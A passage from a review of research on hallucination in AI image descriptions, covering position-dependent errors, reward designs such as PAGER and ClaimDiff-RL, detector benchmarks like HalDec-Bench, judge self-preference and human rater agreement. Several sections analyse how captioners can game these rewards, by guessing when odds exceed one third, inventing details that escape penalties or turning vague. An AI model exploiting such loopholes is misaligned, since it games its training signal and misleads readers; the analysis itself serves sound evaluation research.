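All these measures give the whole description a single score. Hu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Long Captions Fail?*, examined how errors vary from the beginning of a description to its end. Two language models, neither of which saw the photos, compared each captioner's description with a detailed human one. The first split the human description into claims. The second, Qwen3-8B, decided whether the captioner's description supported, contradicted or didn't mention each claim, and quoted the relevant words.

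These verdicts give every sentence in the captioner's description one of three labels:

- Supported: the sentence supports at least one claim from the human description.
- Contradicted: it supports none and contradicts at least one.
- Generic: it does neither.

A sentence is labelled "generic" when neither of the other two labels fits, so a generic sentence isn't always vague. Suppose the human description mentions a brown dog asleep on a grey sofa beside a white lamp. "The lamp is black" is contradicted, and "The room feels peaceful" is generic. "The dog is a three-year-old rescue" is also generic, and so is a correct sentence about the sofa's wooden legs. "A cat sits beside it" is generic too, unless the human description rules out a cat.

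Hu and colleagues applied this method to six captioners' descriptions of 198 photos. They split each description into four parts with about the same number of sentences. The table shows the average of their results across the six models, with more weight given to sentences that concern several claims or fine details.

| Part of the description | Supported | Contradicted | Generic |
|---|---|---|---|
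| First quarter | 53% | 37% | 10% |
| Second quarter | 45% | 47% | 7% |
| Third quarter | 43% | 47% | 10% |
| Last quarter | 33% | 39% | 28% |

Compared with the opening, the contradicted share was 0.10 higher in the middle two quarters and the generic share was 0.18 higher at the end. All six models showed both patterns. Hu and colleagues suggest that models begin with the obvious objects, make more mistakes as they move to finer details, and finish with remarks about atmosphere. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro also became more generic at the end, by 0.13 and 0.12.

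Three of the six models had a smaller share of contradicted claims in the last quarter of their descriptions than in the first. This complicates the idea that a model makes more errors as its own words take attention away from the image. It may instead stop making checkable claims.

The differences between quarters are probably more reliable than the percentages. The contradicted share for Qwen3-VL-8B was 38% to 46%, depending on the quarter. In DOCCI-Critique, raters who looked at the photos found only about 12% of the older Qwen2-VL's sentences wrong. The descriptions and scoring methods differ, but a newer model in the same family is unlikely to be wrong three times as often. However, volunteers who checked a sample of the contradicted sentences against the photos upheld most of the labels.

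Human descriptions showed neither pattern, but this comparison is weak. The researchers judged each human description against claims taken from that same description, so it had little chance of contradicting them.

### A reward with four parts

Hu and colleagues used these findings to design a reward called PAGER. It adds four terms, in which W is the total weight of the claims from the human description:

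- Coverage: (weight of supported claims − 0.5 × weight of contradicted claims) / W
- Detail in the middle: 0.3 × (weight of supported claims about appearance or relations that the middle two quarters mention) / W
- Vague endings: −0.2 × the share of sentences in the last quarter that a language model judges to be generic
- Length: −0.05 × log(1 + characters over the limit), where the limit is 512 characters plus 100 per claim

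Suppose W is 20, the supported claims weigh 10 and the contradicted ones weigh 4. Details in the middle account for 5 of the supported weight. One of the last four sentences is generic, and the description is 99 characters over the limit. The four terms are then 0.400, 0.075, −0.050 and −0.230, which add up to 0.195. The length penalty rises steeply at first and then flattens, so going from 1,000 to 2,000 characters over the limit adds only 0.035 to it.

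The length term was necessary because a model trained on coverage alone repeated and reworded the most valuable details. In the main experiment, Qwen3-VL-4B wrote eight descriptions of each photo, and training made those with above-average rewards more likely. The table compares the trained model with the original and with CapRL, a competing method that rewards a description if a language model can use it to answer questions about the image.

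| Measure | Original | CapRL | PAGER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in contradicted share, middle against opening | 0.096 | 0.125 | 0.036 |
| Last quarter: supported | 29.0% | 39.5% | 43.6% |
| Last quarter: contradicted | 29.8% | 28.3% | 23.5% |
| Last quarter: generic | 41.2% | 32.2% | 32.9% |

These shares count every sentence equally. PAGER reduced errors in the middle of descriptions, and its endings had more supported sentences without more contradicted ones. A simpler reward, with a single bonus that grew towards the end of the description, cut the share of generic sentences in the last quarter to 30.7% but raised the share of contradicted ones to 29.1%. This is good evidence for treating errors and vagueness separately. PAGER's improvement also held when the judge was DeepSeek-V3.2, a language model not used in the training.

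The gain in information is less impressive. On one of the two sets of test photos, the average description grew from 257 tokens to 412, while the number of facts per 100 tokens fell from 5.5 to 3.4. Multiplying the two gives about 14 facts per description both before and after training. On the other set, the same calculation gives a rise from about 12 facts to 14, although the descriptions were 85% longer. Judges in pairwise comparisons strongly preferred PAGER's descriptions to the original model's, so the extra length may have made the text more useful in ways this count doesn't measure, or it may just have made the text look more thorough.

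Descriptions of a photo of an old arcade machine show both progress and remaining errors. The original model ended with a remark about a "nostalgic moment of arcade gaming". CapRL misread the game's title, *Cruis'n World*, as "Crashin' World" and then guessed that it was a version of *Crash Bandicoot*. PAGER read the title correctly and kept to visible parts of the machine for longer. But it described dinosaurs on the sign, where the human description has a kangaroo, and ended with a statement that it had included no speculative details.

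PAGER's reward can still encourage guessing. A supported claim earns 1 point per unit of weight, a contradicted one loses 0.5, and an omitted one earns nothing. If the model is right with probability p, the expected reward for guessing is positive when p − 0.5 × (1 − p) > 0, or when p exceeds one third. A captioner with a 40% chance of being right about a colour therefore scores higher on average by stating it than by leaving it out.

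Relying on human descriptions leaves another gap. Hu and colleagues argue that the coverage term would penalise a model for replacing vague endings with invented details, but it does so only when an invention contradicts a claim in the human description. The judge for vague endings checks whether a sentence is concrete, not whether it is true. An invented cat at the end of the description could therefore avoid both penalties. Correct details that the human writer omitted earn nothing in the coverage term, so the reward also does little to encourage them.

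### Comparing two descriptions against the image

*ClaimDiff-RL* avoids some of these problems by showing the judge the image. The judge, Gemini 3 Pro, also receives the captioner's description and a reference description that the same model wrote earlier. It lists the differences between the two texts and checks each one against the image. For each difference, it may find that one description is right, that both are or that neither is. The captioner can therefore get credit for a correct detail that the reference leaves out, such as a cushion.

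The judge then gives each error a severity level:

| Level | Typical error | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Style, tone or subjective interpretation | 1 |
| 2 | Missing or incomplete factual detail | 1.25 |
| 3 | False object, identity, count or relation | 1.6 |

Let D be the number of differences, E_A the total weight of the captioner's errors and E_B the total weight of the reference's errors. The researchers tested two rewards:

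actor-only reward = 1 − E_A / (1.6 × D)

relative reward = 0.5 − 0.5 × (E_A − E_B) / (1.6 × D)

Suppose the judge finds four differences. The captioner invents a cat (1.6) and omits the lamp (1.25), while the reference has one minor error (1). Then E_A is 2.85, and the actor-only reward is 1 − 2.85/6.4 = 0.55. The relative reward is 0.5 − 0.5 × 1.85/6.4 = 0.36. The relative reward lets the captioner gain from details that the reference gets wrong or leaves out, so it encourages fuller descriptions. If the judge finds no differences, the captioner gets a neutral reward, because a full score would encourage it to write very little.

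The severity weights control how cautious the model becomes. The researchers trained Qwen3-VL-32B with the relative reward and three sets of weights, then tested it on 160 photos with human descriptions.

| Weights for levels 1, 2 and 3 | Hallucinations per description | Omissions per description |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 2.18 | 0.49 |
| 1, 1.25, 1.6 | 1.60 | 0.76 |
| 1, 1.5, 2 | 1.32 | 0.92 |

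Higher weights for serious errors reduced hallucinations but increased omissions. Hallucinations fell by more than omissions rose, so the total dropped from 2.67 to 2.24. The best setting still depends on how much a reader minds a false detail compared with a missing one.

For comparison, the researchers trained the same model on a single score from 0 to 10 for the whole description. The model soon hallucinated less, but its descriptions became much shorter and omitted more. Its object-counting score on a public benchmark fell from 44.1 to 37.0, or to 31.1 when the judge saw no reference. Training on claim differences with the relative reward raised it to 49.8, slightly above Gemini 3 Pro's 48.5. For the single score, the researchers had instructed the judge to consider coverage and to penalise hallucination more than omission, but this did not stop the model from saying less.

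The method depends heavily on one model, Gemini 3 Pro, which wrote the reference descriptions, judged the training examples and scored the final test. The judge checks only the points where the two descriptions differ, so it misses any mistake they share. Three experts reviewed about 300 of Gemini's labels and accepted 87%, which is enough to compare averages but leaves many individual labels wrong.

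The final test counts only claims that the image contradicts, so we can learn little from it about over-specific ones. The training instructions are less clear about whether over-specific claims count as errors. They list "fabricated content" among the major errors, and a judge might apply that to a claim about the dog's age.

### Should a model hedge?

*ClaimDiff-RL* penalises hedges about things the image clearly shows, such as "the dog is possibly brown", so that a model can't avoid penalties by hedging everything. The judge's instructions allow a hedge when the image is ambiguous.

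Mickus and colleagues, by contrast, consider hedges desirable, and a hedge helps a reader who can't see the image tell a guess from an observation. Hu and colleagues' reward doesn't address hedging, but they warn that people may trust fluent, detailed descriptions too much, and they recommend that systems communicate uncertainty clearly.

The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because hedging withholds information only when the detail is plainly visible. When the image leaves something open, a hedge tells the reader so. It is hard to build a reward that distinguishes these cases, and *ClaimDiff-RL* has a second penalty that treats them the same. A program counts phrases such as "possibly", "appears" and "looks like", and allows one for every 90 words. Each further hedge multiplies the reward by about 0.905. A 200-word description with five hedges has three too many, so it keeps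 74% of its reward, even if the image justifies all five.

With this penalty, hedges fell from 1.75 to 0.89 per 100 words. Hallucinations fell slightly, from 1.60 to 1.52 per description, and omissions rose from 0.76 to 0.80. On a larger set of photos, the captioner made 0.68 more errors per description than the reference, up from 0.52. The smaller test excludes claims that can't be checked against the image, so its results don't reveal whether the model dropped its uncertain claims or began to state them as facts. If the model changed "possibly a rescue" to "a rescue", the hedge count would fall and the hallucination count would stay the same.

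A fairer test would sort the hedged claims by whether the image shows the answer. The reward could then penalise "possibly brown" and accept "possibly an older dog", while treating a definite age as an error. The judge would have to recognise when an image doesn't contain the answer, as raters do when they choose "neutral".

### Details about people

Claims about people raise concerns beyond accuracy. OpenAI's 2023 system card for GPT-4V, a document about the model's risks, defines an "ungrounded inference" as a conclusion that neither the image nor the user's text justifies. This is close to an over-specific claim. When a tester showed an early version a photo of a woman and asked it to advise her, the model talked about body weight and body positivity. OpenAI trained the released version to refuse requests for ungrounded inferences about people. It called this approach conservative and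 hoped to allow more answers in low-risk situations later.

Refusing to describe people deprives blind users of information that sighted people get at a glance. The same document reported that blind users often wanted to know what people looked like, including themselves and people they met. A model can meet this need by describing someone's hair or clothes, without guessing at their job, religion or health.

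Rewards for detail can instead push models to be more specific. A person's name is about as specific as a description can be under Kapur and colleagues' definition. *ClaimDiff-RL* instructs the model to name celebrities when generating its test descriptions, and its severity scale treats a wrong identity as a major error. Neither the instructions nor the scale accounts for whether the person would want to be named. Hu and colleagues mention that captioning systems could expose sensitive information or support surveillance and profiling, but their reward has no term for these risks.

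Some unwelcome details, such as a scar or a person's weight, are plainly visible in the image. A rater would have to mark claims about them as supported, because the labels record only whether a claim fits the image, not whether the model should have made it.

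## Finding the errors of strong models: what detectors catch and miss in 2026

A reward for accuracy only works if the judge can recognise a wrong claim, which gets harder as captioners improve. In *HalDec-Bench*, Saito, Shinoda and colleagues (2026) measured how much harder by collecting descriptions from old and new captioners, having people label every sentence, and testing 21 detectors on the results.

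### What the benchmark contains

HalDec-Bench has about 104,300 labelled sentences, 87,500 of them correct and 16,800 incorrect. Ten captioners wrote about 93,000 of them. The oldest captioner is ShareGPT, a small model from 2023, and the newest are GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, from the second half of 2025. The remaining 11,000 sentences are prompts paired with the pictures that image generators made from them. The figures below exclude these prompts unless otherwise noted.

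The captioners described up to 2,000 images from COCO and the broader CC12M collection, though GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro described only about 500 each. The prompt was chosen at random from five wordings, two of which told the model to include only what it could see clearly or determine confidently. The error rates might therefore be higher for someone who just asks for a description.

Raters labelled each sentence correct, incorrect or unknown. For incorrect sentences, they also marked the wrong words and chose an error type. There are eight named types and a ninth called "other":

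- object: a dog called a cat
- attribute: a red car called blue
- number: three people where there are two
- text: a misread shop sign
- relation: a man riding a horse when he is standing next to it
- location: a cup on the table when it is on the floor
- direction: a person facing left who faces right
- illusion: a bird where there is none

Attribute errors were the most common type for many captioners. Captioners made more mistakes on illustrations and images full of text than on buildings and scenery.

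### Where the over-specific claims went this time

Raters chose "unknown" when they couldn't determine whether a sentence was correct. The instructions give the examples of an object too small to recognise and something no photo shows, such as a smell or the wind. In an earlier version of the benchmark, reviewers also moved sentences that were difficult to judge into this category, to keep ambiguous cases out of the test (Saito, Shinoda and colleagues, 2025, *AlignBench*).

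The published counts and scores leave out every "unknown" sentence. For the dog on the sofa, "A cat sits beside it" would stay in the test as incorrect, but "The dog is a three-year-old rescue" and "It is late afternoon" would probably drop out. A detector would then get the same score whether it flagged the dog's age or accepted it. DOCCI-Critique would have counted the sentence about the dog's age as an error.

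This makes the labels cleaner, but it means HalDec-Bench mostly tests for conflicting claims. The "unknown" label also mixes two situations that matter differently to a reader. A sharper photo might show what an object is when it is too small to recognise, but no photo would show whether a dog is a rescue.

### How often captioners err

The first two columns of figures come from Saito and colleagues' counts. The last column is calculated from those counts, assuming that errors in different sentences are independent.

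| Captioner | Sentences per description | Sentences with an error | Descriptions with an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| ShareGPT | 8.8 | 26.6% | 93% |
| Llama-4, 109B | 7.4 | 14.8% | 69% |
| GPT-4o | 6.4 | 8.2% | 42% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 5.0 | 7.6% | 33% |
| GPT-5 | 4.5 | 6.5% | 26% |

By this estimate, about a quarter of GPT-5's descriptions contain at least one wrong sentence. GPT-5's advantage over GPT-4o comes partly from writing shorter descriptions.

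GPT-4o's 8.2% is nearly three times the 2.9% that Gordon and colleagues found on DOCCI-Critique, even though the lower figure includes over-specific claims. The two studies used different photos and different procedures. Gordon and colleagues counted a sentence as wrong only if a majority of five raters said it was. Saito and colleagues reviewed a sentence themselves if any two raters, or one they particularly trusted, had called it incorrect, so they probably caught small errors that a majority would have overlooked. They also checked a sample of their final labels and found few mistakes.

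### Better captioners make errors that are harder to detect

Each detector saw an image and only one sentence of its description. Most of the detectors are general vision-language models, which Saito and colleagues asked for a score from 0 to 100. They computed the AUROC separately for each captioner's sentences, and the average in the table covers eight captioners.

| Detector | ShareGPT's sentences | GPT-4o's | GPT-5's | Gemini 3 Pro's | Average |
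|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TripletCLIP | 50.7% | 53.9% | 52.6% | 51.3% | 52.0% |
| GPT-4o | 75.8% | 58.2% | 55.9% | 58.9% | 65.9% |
| Qwen3, 235B | 81.9% | 65.5% | 57.6% | 54.2% | 68.8% |
| Llama-4, 400B | 81.1% | 71.9% | 65.1% | 53.0% | 72.1% |
| GPT-5-mini | 81.5% | 69.7% | 64.1% | 55.1% | 73.4% |
| GPT-5 | 85.4% | 72.3% | 69.8% | 60.4% | 77.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 85.2% | 80.7% | 75.8% | 54.2% | 79.8% |

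TripletCLIP, a version of CLIP trained to learn how objects and attributes combine, still does little better than guessing. Every other detector in the table does much worse on the newest captioners than on ShareGPT. Saito and colleagues suggest that strong captioners get most of a scene right, so their remaining mistakes are subtle. Small differences in the GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro columns may be due to chance, because those captioners produced only about 145 and 190 incorrect sentences.

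Even the best result on GPT-5's sentences, an AUROC of 75.8%, can mean that most flagged sentences are correct. Suppose the scores of correct and incorrect sentences follow two bell curves of the same width. A threshold that catches half of the incorrect sentences would then also flag about 16% of the correct ones. In 1,000 sentences by GPT-5, the detector would catch about 33 of the 65 errors and raise about 150 false alarms, so fewer than one flag in five would be right.

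Detectors score much higher on older tests. GPT-5-mini's AUROC is 94.6% on FOIL, where each error is a single swapped noun, and 85.4% on M-HalDetect, where the errors come from InstructBLIP. Success on other visual tasks also doesn't reliably predict how well a model detects errors. The largest Qwen3 model beats Llama-4 on MMMU, which tests knowledge and reasoning with questions about images, but Llama-4 is better at detecting errors.

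### Detectors and their own sentences

Gemini 3 Pro is the best detector on average, but it scores only 54.2% on sentences it wrote itself. Saito and colleagues attribute results like this to self-preference, a model's tendency to favour its own output. Similarly, LLaVA-OneVision accepted nearly everything a LLaVA-OneVision captioner had written on DOCCI-Critique.

Self-preference probably explains only part of why Gemini 3 Pro does worse at detecting errors in its own sentences, because every detector does poorly on them. As detectors, Gemini 3 Pro averages 84.8% and GPT-5 82.2% on sentences from the other six captioners in the comparison. On Gemini 3 Pro's sentences, GPT-5 drops by 22 points and Gemini 3 Pro by 31. If GPT-5's drop measures how hard the sentences are, difficulty accounts for roughly two-thirds of Gemini 3 Pro's drop, and self-preference for at most the rest.

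The evidence is clearer for the smaller Llama-4 model. Its AUROC on its own sentences is 59.9%, while Gemini 3 Pro reaches 83.0% on the same sentences. GPT-5 shows little sign of the problem, since its AUROC of 69.8% on its own sentences is the second-best of any detector on them.

If a detector raised the scores of all its own sentences equally, its AUROC would not fall, because the AUROC compares sentences by the same captioner. For the AUROC to fall, the detector has to be especially lenient towards its own incorrect sentences. GPT-4o was: it scored its own incorrect sentences higher than Llama-4's incorrect ones and nearly as high as its own correct ones, probably because it misreads the same part of the image when captioning and when scoring.

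Detecting the errors of strong models matters for training. In *ClaimDiff-RL*, Gemini 3 Pro judged captioners against reference descriptions it had written itself, so it had to detect its own mistakes.

### Opening sentences and plausible sentences

Detectors also give higher scores to sentences from the beginning of a description, whether or not they are correct. Saito and colleagues found this with GPT-4o and Llama-4 as detectors. Neither model received information about a sentence's position, so they must have been responding to the kind of sentence that comes first, usually a general overview of the scene.

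Trusting a caption's first sentence is reasonable on average, because captioners make fewer errors there than in the second to fourth sentences. But this trust makes the errors in first sentences easier to miss, and those may be the worst for a reader, since the first sentence usually identifies what the picture shows.

Showing the detector the preceding sentences made little difference. GPT-5-mini's AUROC rose by one point on ShareGPT's sentences and fell by one or two points on sentences from two other captioners. VNLI-Critique, which was built to take the earlier text as input, does use it, but the extra text seemed to distract the general models.

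Saito and colleagues then measured how probable each sentence was under Llama-4's language model, pairing it with a random image to reduce the influence of the picture. The incorrect sentences were more probable than the correct ones, and the trend was similar with the right image, possibly because correct sentences often describe something specific to the photo, while invented details come from what such photos usually contain.

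The result fits the explanation that language habits cause hallucination, and it suggests why a detector would miss the errors. If the detector was trained on similar text, the same habits would lead it to rate the false sentence as plausible. But Llama-4 can't be using plausibility alone, because it would then score the incorrect sentences higher than the correct ones, and its AUROC on ShareGPT would be below 50% instead of 81%.

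### Directions, counts and the exact words

Detectors were weakest on errors of direction and number. On average, they gave sentences with these errors higher scores than sentences with other kinds of error. One description wrongly says that a cardinal's head is turned to the left, and another wrongly puts three people in the background of a street scene. A general impression of the picture doesn't help with either error, because the detector has to work out which way the beak points or find and count every person.

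Finding the wrong words within a sentence is even harder. Saito and colleagues told four models that a sentence contained an error and asked them to bracket the wrong part. A bracketed phrase counted as correct if its overlap with the raters' phrase (the number of words in both, divided by the number in at least one) was at least 0.3. The averages in the table also cover prompts paired with generated pictures.

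| Model | Marked phrases that were correct | Average overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5, 32B | 17.2% | 12.9% |
| GPT-4o mini | 22.5% | 18.5% |
| Llama-4, 109B | 23.3% | 19.1% |
| Llama-4, 400B | 24.2% | 19.6% |

The average overlap is so low that the models must often have marked the wrong detail, although some failures are only disagreements about where a phrase begins and ends, like those between the raters of M-HalDetect. The test did not include GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro, which might do better. A method that rewrites flagged sentences needs the right detail to be marked, because otherwise the rewriting model may remove a correct detail and leave the error in place.

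### What improves detection

The simplest improvement is to average the scores of two detectors.

| Sentences by | Llama-4 (109B) and GPT-5-mini, averaged | Change from the better of the two |
|---|---|---|
| ShareGPT | 86.0% | +4.5 |
| GPT-4o | 73.9% | +4.2 |
| GPT-5 | 68.7% | +2.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.9% | +1.7 |
| Llama-4, 109B | 72.3% | −0.7 |

Averaging the scores of two fairly cheap detectors slightly beat GPT-5 on ShareGPT's sentences. The gain from averaging is smallest where detection is worst, because combining two near-random scores can't add much. On Llama-4's sentences, where one of the two detectors was Llama-4 itself, the pair did worse than GPT-5-mini alone.

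A single detector can also improve when it reasons before scoring and when its scores are averaged over several runs. On GPT-4o's sentences, the smaller Llama-4's AUROC was 67.5% when it scored them immediately and 71.1% when it first wrote two or three sentences of reasoning. Averaging the scores from five runs with reasoning raised it to 74.4%, and averaging ten raised it to 75.0%. Reasoning was less dependable for GPT-4.1-mini, whose AUROC fell from 65.8% to 63.4% on the same sentences but rose by 0.4 to 2.4 points on those of four other captioners.

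A weak detector can still lower a dataset's error rate if most of the text can be discarded. Saito and colleagues kept only the 20% of GPT-4o's sentences that Llama-4 scored highest, which reduced the share with an error from 8.2% to 5.0%.

They also tested whether such filtering helps in training. They had a Qwen model write 5 million captions, then trained CLIP to match images and texts using about 1 million of them. CLIP ranked the right COCO photo in its top five for 56.3% of texts when the captions were chosen at random, and for 58.6% when Qwen3 had scored them highly. Filtering improved results on three of the four retrieval tests and made them slightly worse on one.

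However, the filtered text may not be representative. Detectors give higher scores to general opening sentences, so a filter that keeps the highest-scoring sentences will probably keep too many of them. A captioner trained on the filtered text could learn to be accurate by being vague, which is also the problem with rewarding accuracy alone.

### Reward models as judges

A reward model often has to choose between two whole answers, whereas a detector judges one sentence. *VL-RewardBench* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2024) tests this choice with 1,250 pairs of answers. Of these, 749 are about hallucination and come from existing training sets, including the human corrections of RLHF-V and the machine-labelled pairs of RLAIF-V. The rest cover general requests and reasoning problems. A judge sees each pair five times, with the order of the answers shuffled, and the answer it picks most often counts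 as its choice.

| Judge | Hallucination pairs | Reasoning pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 72.5% | 64.2% |
| GPT-4o | 67.6% | 70.5% |
| Llama-3.2, 90B | 57.3% | 61.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55.0% | 62.3% |
| Qwen2-VL, 72B | 32.8% | 58.0% |
| Qwen2-VL, 7B | 19.1% | 51.1% |

These are 2024 models, so the table is weak evidence of how well a current judge would do. Some scores fall far below the 50% expected from guessing because of how the pairs were chosen. Li and colleagues ran four small models on a large pool of pairs and kept only the pairs that all four got wrong. People then checked the labels and removed pairs that were ambiguous or differed only in style. Qwen2-VL 7B was one of the four, so this selection ensured that it would score very low. On pairs drawn at random, the Gemini models were right more than 95% of the time.

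During training, a reward model scores both ordinary pairs and pairs in which several models wrongly score a plausible falsehood as correct. The 95% estimates its performance on the ordinary pairs, and the lower figures show its performance on the second kind, which leads to reward hacking.

Li and colleagues conclude that judges fail mainly at basic perception and less at reasoning. GPT-4o mini, for instance, misjudged 67.9% of the pairs about whether an object exists, while the average error rate on reasoning pairs was 41.8%. The comparison is unfair because the small models had filtered the hallucination pairs for difficulty but not the reasoning pairs, so the hallucination pairs were bound to look harder.

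Their experiment with a trained judge is more informative. A 7B LLaVA model gained 14.7 points across the benchmark after training to score answers one at a time, and 9.2 points after training to compare two answers. The version that scored single answers was 9.1 points ahead on the hallucination pairs, but the version that compared answers was better at reasoning. The hallucination result agrees with RLAIF-V, where a labeller did far better on separate claims than on whole answers.

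Later benchmarks cover a wider range of tasks, but hallucination is not always among them. *Multimodal RewardBench* (Yasunaga, Zettlemoyer and Ghazvininejad, 2025) contains 5,211 pairs with expert labels in six domains, from general correctness to safety, but none of the six is hallucination. The best judges reached 72%. *VLRMBench* (Ruan, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) tests 26 models on 12,634 questions in three areas, one of which is hallucination. *Advancing Multimodal Judge Models through a Capability-Oriented Benchmark and MCTS-Driven Data Generation* (Chen, Yao and colleagues, 2026) instead tests judges for particular weaknesses, such as a preference for longer answers and a failure to notice errors in the middle of an argument.

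### Two ways to miss a visible error

When a judge model approves a false claim, it may have misread the image, or it may have read the image correctly and approved the claim anyway. *Mitigating Perceptual Judgment Bias in Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) distinguishes the two cases by waiting until the judge has preferred an answer with a visual error, then asking it directly about the misdescribed detail. Suppose the judge approved "a cat sits beside the dog" for an image with no cat. If it answers "yes" when asked whether there is a cat, it misperceived the image. If it answers "no", it had the correct information but followed the plausible text.

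The two failures need different remedies. Splitting a description into short questions should help with the second, because it forces the judge to use what it can already see in the image. It can't help with the first, which requires either better vision or a second judge that misreads different things.

### How well the newest models see

Benchmarks from late 2026 suggest that perception remains a weak point even for models that do very well on other tasks. These benchmarks test models with questions about pictures rather than by having them write descriptions, so they don't measure hallucination rates. But a model that can't answer a question about a detail is also unable to check a claim about it.

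In *Humanity’s First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models 544 questions that people find easy. One asks how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them, and another the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. When they had to be right every time, across repeated tries and close variants of a question, the average was 85.8%.

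Visual perception accounted for 73% of all wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with visual perception than with questions about text and symbols. The share depends on the mix of questions, and Kelly and colleagues started from questions that at least one of five models sometimes got wrong. Still, the finding fits the results on HalDec-Bench, where reasoning raised the AUROC on some captioners' sentences and lowered it on others'.

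Detailed image descriptions often include many counts, colours and pieces of lettering. *HumanSightBench* (2026) tests 21 visual abilities and finds counting the hardest. Eight models attempted each of 2,876 items three times. All eight failed every attempt on 61.8% of the counting items, 37.2% of the text-reading items and 16.0% of items overall. The researchers later added GPT-6 Astra, which ranked first outright in 11 abilities but trailed another model on colour. The best score of any model on reading text was 45.3%.

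Some tasks are too hard for nearly every model. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) uses puzzles that require looking over a picture piece by piece, such as counting its separate regions. In July 2026, the best of six models, GPT-5.5, solved 9 of 85 (about 11%), and Claude Fable 5 solved 3. Three people averaged 96.1%. The puzzles are artificial, so the gap between models and people is surely smaller on ordinary photos.

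A second judge is more likely to catch what the first one misses if their mistakes overlap less, and the evidence on overlap is mixed. In *An Exam for Active Observers*, the models mostly solved different puzzles, which would favour combining them. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) suggests that models often share mistakes. It classifies 8,573 wrong answers to questions that call for visual intuition, attributing 53% to perception and only 5% to abstract reasoning. On questions that at least five models got wrong, typically 80% of the models that failed did so for the same reason, such as missing a decisive visual cue. Two judges from different companies may therefore overlook the same detail, and averaging their scores would only make the wrong verdict look more certain.

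## How far human raters can be relied on

Researchers score detectors against human labels, so those labels need checking too. If a rater overlooks a cat that is mentioned in a description but absent from the image, a detector that correctly flags it is marked wrong, and a reward model trained on the same labels learns to accept the error. Mickus and colleagues provide unusually detailed evidence in SHEEP, a dataset built to compare how raters judge errors by models and errors by people.

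### SHEEP: three raters for every answer

SHEEP contains 20,000 answers to questions about images, divided equally among Chinese, English, French and Italian. Five models, including Gemma 3 and Qwen3-VL, wrote 18,400 of them. The other 1,600 come from people who deliberately included an error. The questions and images are harder than usual. Some come from *HaloQuest*, which was designed to provoke hallucinations, and the rest involve photos of unusual things, such as three-legged cats.

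Each language had about 12 raters, mostly European university students, who judged roughly 1,250 answers each over a month. Three raters read every answer. They marked the smallest stretch of text that would have to change and gave it one of five labels:

- invention: something that is not in the image
- mischaracterisation: something that is in the image but described wrongly
- misread text
- miscounting
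- other

Claims that can't be checked against the image generally count as errors, while hedging words don't. But over-specific claims have no separate label, so a rater who objected to "three-year-old" might have chosen "invention", "mischaracterisation" or "other". The results therefore don't show how often raters found such claims or agreed about them.

The answers came from three sources. The researchers picked 9,200 model answers at random. They then used Gemma 3 to label answers and picked another 9,200, so that the sample would contain more of the rarer types of error. People also wrote 400 answers in the style of a model, and translation software, with human corrections, turned these into 1,600. Each written answer had to contain one type of error that a rater could find from the image without a web search.

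| Agreement on | Random model answers | Preselected model answers | Human-written answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether there is any error | 0.41 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| Type of error, all answers | 0.35 | 0.41 | 0.47 |
| Type of error, where all raters marked one | 0.43 | 0.50 | 0.63 |

The first row uses the formula that sets chance agreement at 0.5, so a score of 0.41 means that two raters gave the same verdict on about 70% of answers. They agreed on about 79% of human-written answers. The other rows use the ordinary correction for chance, so their scores can't be compared with the first row's.

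Agreement was probably highest on the human-written answers because the writers had to make their errors discoverable and had tried the rating task themselves. The preselected answers contain many errors that were at least clear enough for Gemma 3 to detect. The random answers were unfiltered, so they include whatever borderline claims the models made. Agreement was lowest on these answers, even though most of their ratings marked no error, which should make agreement easier.

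Agreement varied about as much with the source model and the language. Raters' agreement on whether an answer contained an error was 0.50 for Gemma 3 and 0.30 for Qwen3-VL. It was 0.50 in Chinese and 0.32 in French. Each language had its own group of raters, so the French result may reflect the raters as much as the text.

### Marking the same error differently

Raters often agreed that an answer was wrong but marked different words. On the preselected answers, the stretches of text marked by two raters had an average overlap of 0.42, or 0.31 when the labels also had to match.

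In one French example, a model was asked what a black sheep was doing and answered that it was grazing, with its head down, on the surrounding green lawn. All three raters called this an invention, but one marked four separate phrases, another marked two longer stretches, and the third marked the entire answer. Their average overlap is about 0.59, even though they agreed on both the verdict and the type. A low overlap score can therefore come entirely from raters' different habits in marking text.

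Gemma 3 had labelled the same answer a mischaracterisation. Raters and writers also confused mischaracterisation with invention, and the definitions make this hard to avoid. Calling a taxi a bus is a mischaracterisation because the taxi exists, while mentioning a red bus in a picture without one is an invention. If a description of the dog photo mentions a vase beside the sofa, where there is only a lamp, the right label depends on whether the model mistook the lamp for a vase or made the vase up, and the text doesn't show which. Actions have the same problem, since the instructions list "imagined actions" under invention and a wrong activity under mischaracterisation.

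This confusion does little harm to reward model training if both labels count as errors. It matters more to a researcher testing whether a new method reduces inventions in particular.

### Errors that raters missed

Every human-written answer contains a known error, so these answers also test the raters. Raters sometimes marked nothing in them. Mickus and colleagues think this is partly because what counts as a hallucination is subjective, and partly because some errors are too subtle to expect raters to catch.

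The agreement score gives a rough idea of how often this happened. If every planted error were equally easy to find and the raters worked independently, agreement on 79% of answers would mean each rater marked an error in about 88% of them. A majority of three such raters would catch about 96%. This is close to the result of the 2017 FOIL study, in which raters rejected 95% of wrong captions by majority vote. But some errors are harder to find than others, and three raters may all miss the same one, so a majority vote helps less with subtle errors than this calculation suggests.

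### Can human-written errors replace model errors?

Test sets made from model output go out of date as developers replace the models. Human-written errors would avoid this problem, and could be used instead if they gave the same ranking of detectors. Mickus and colleagues tested this with ten models as judges, from three families, with 2 billion to 38 billion parameters. They calculated each judge's F1 in each language, which gave 40 scores for each source of text, and correlated the scores on human-written answers with those on each model's answers.

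| Answers written by | Correlation with scores on human-written answers |
|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT | 0.92 |
| MiniCPM-V 4.5 | 0.87 |
| Gemma 3 | 0.80 |
| InternVL3 | 0.77 |
| Qwen3-VL | 0.71 |

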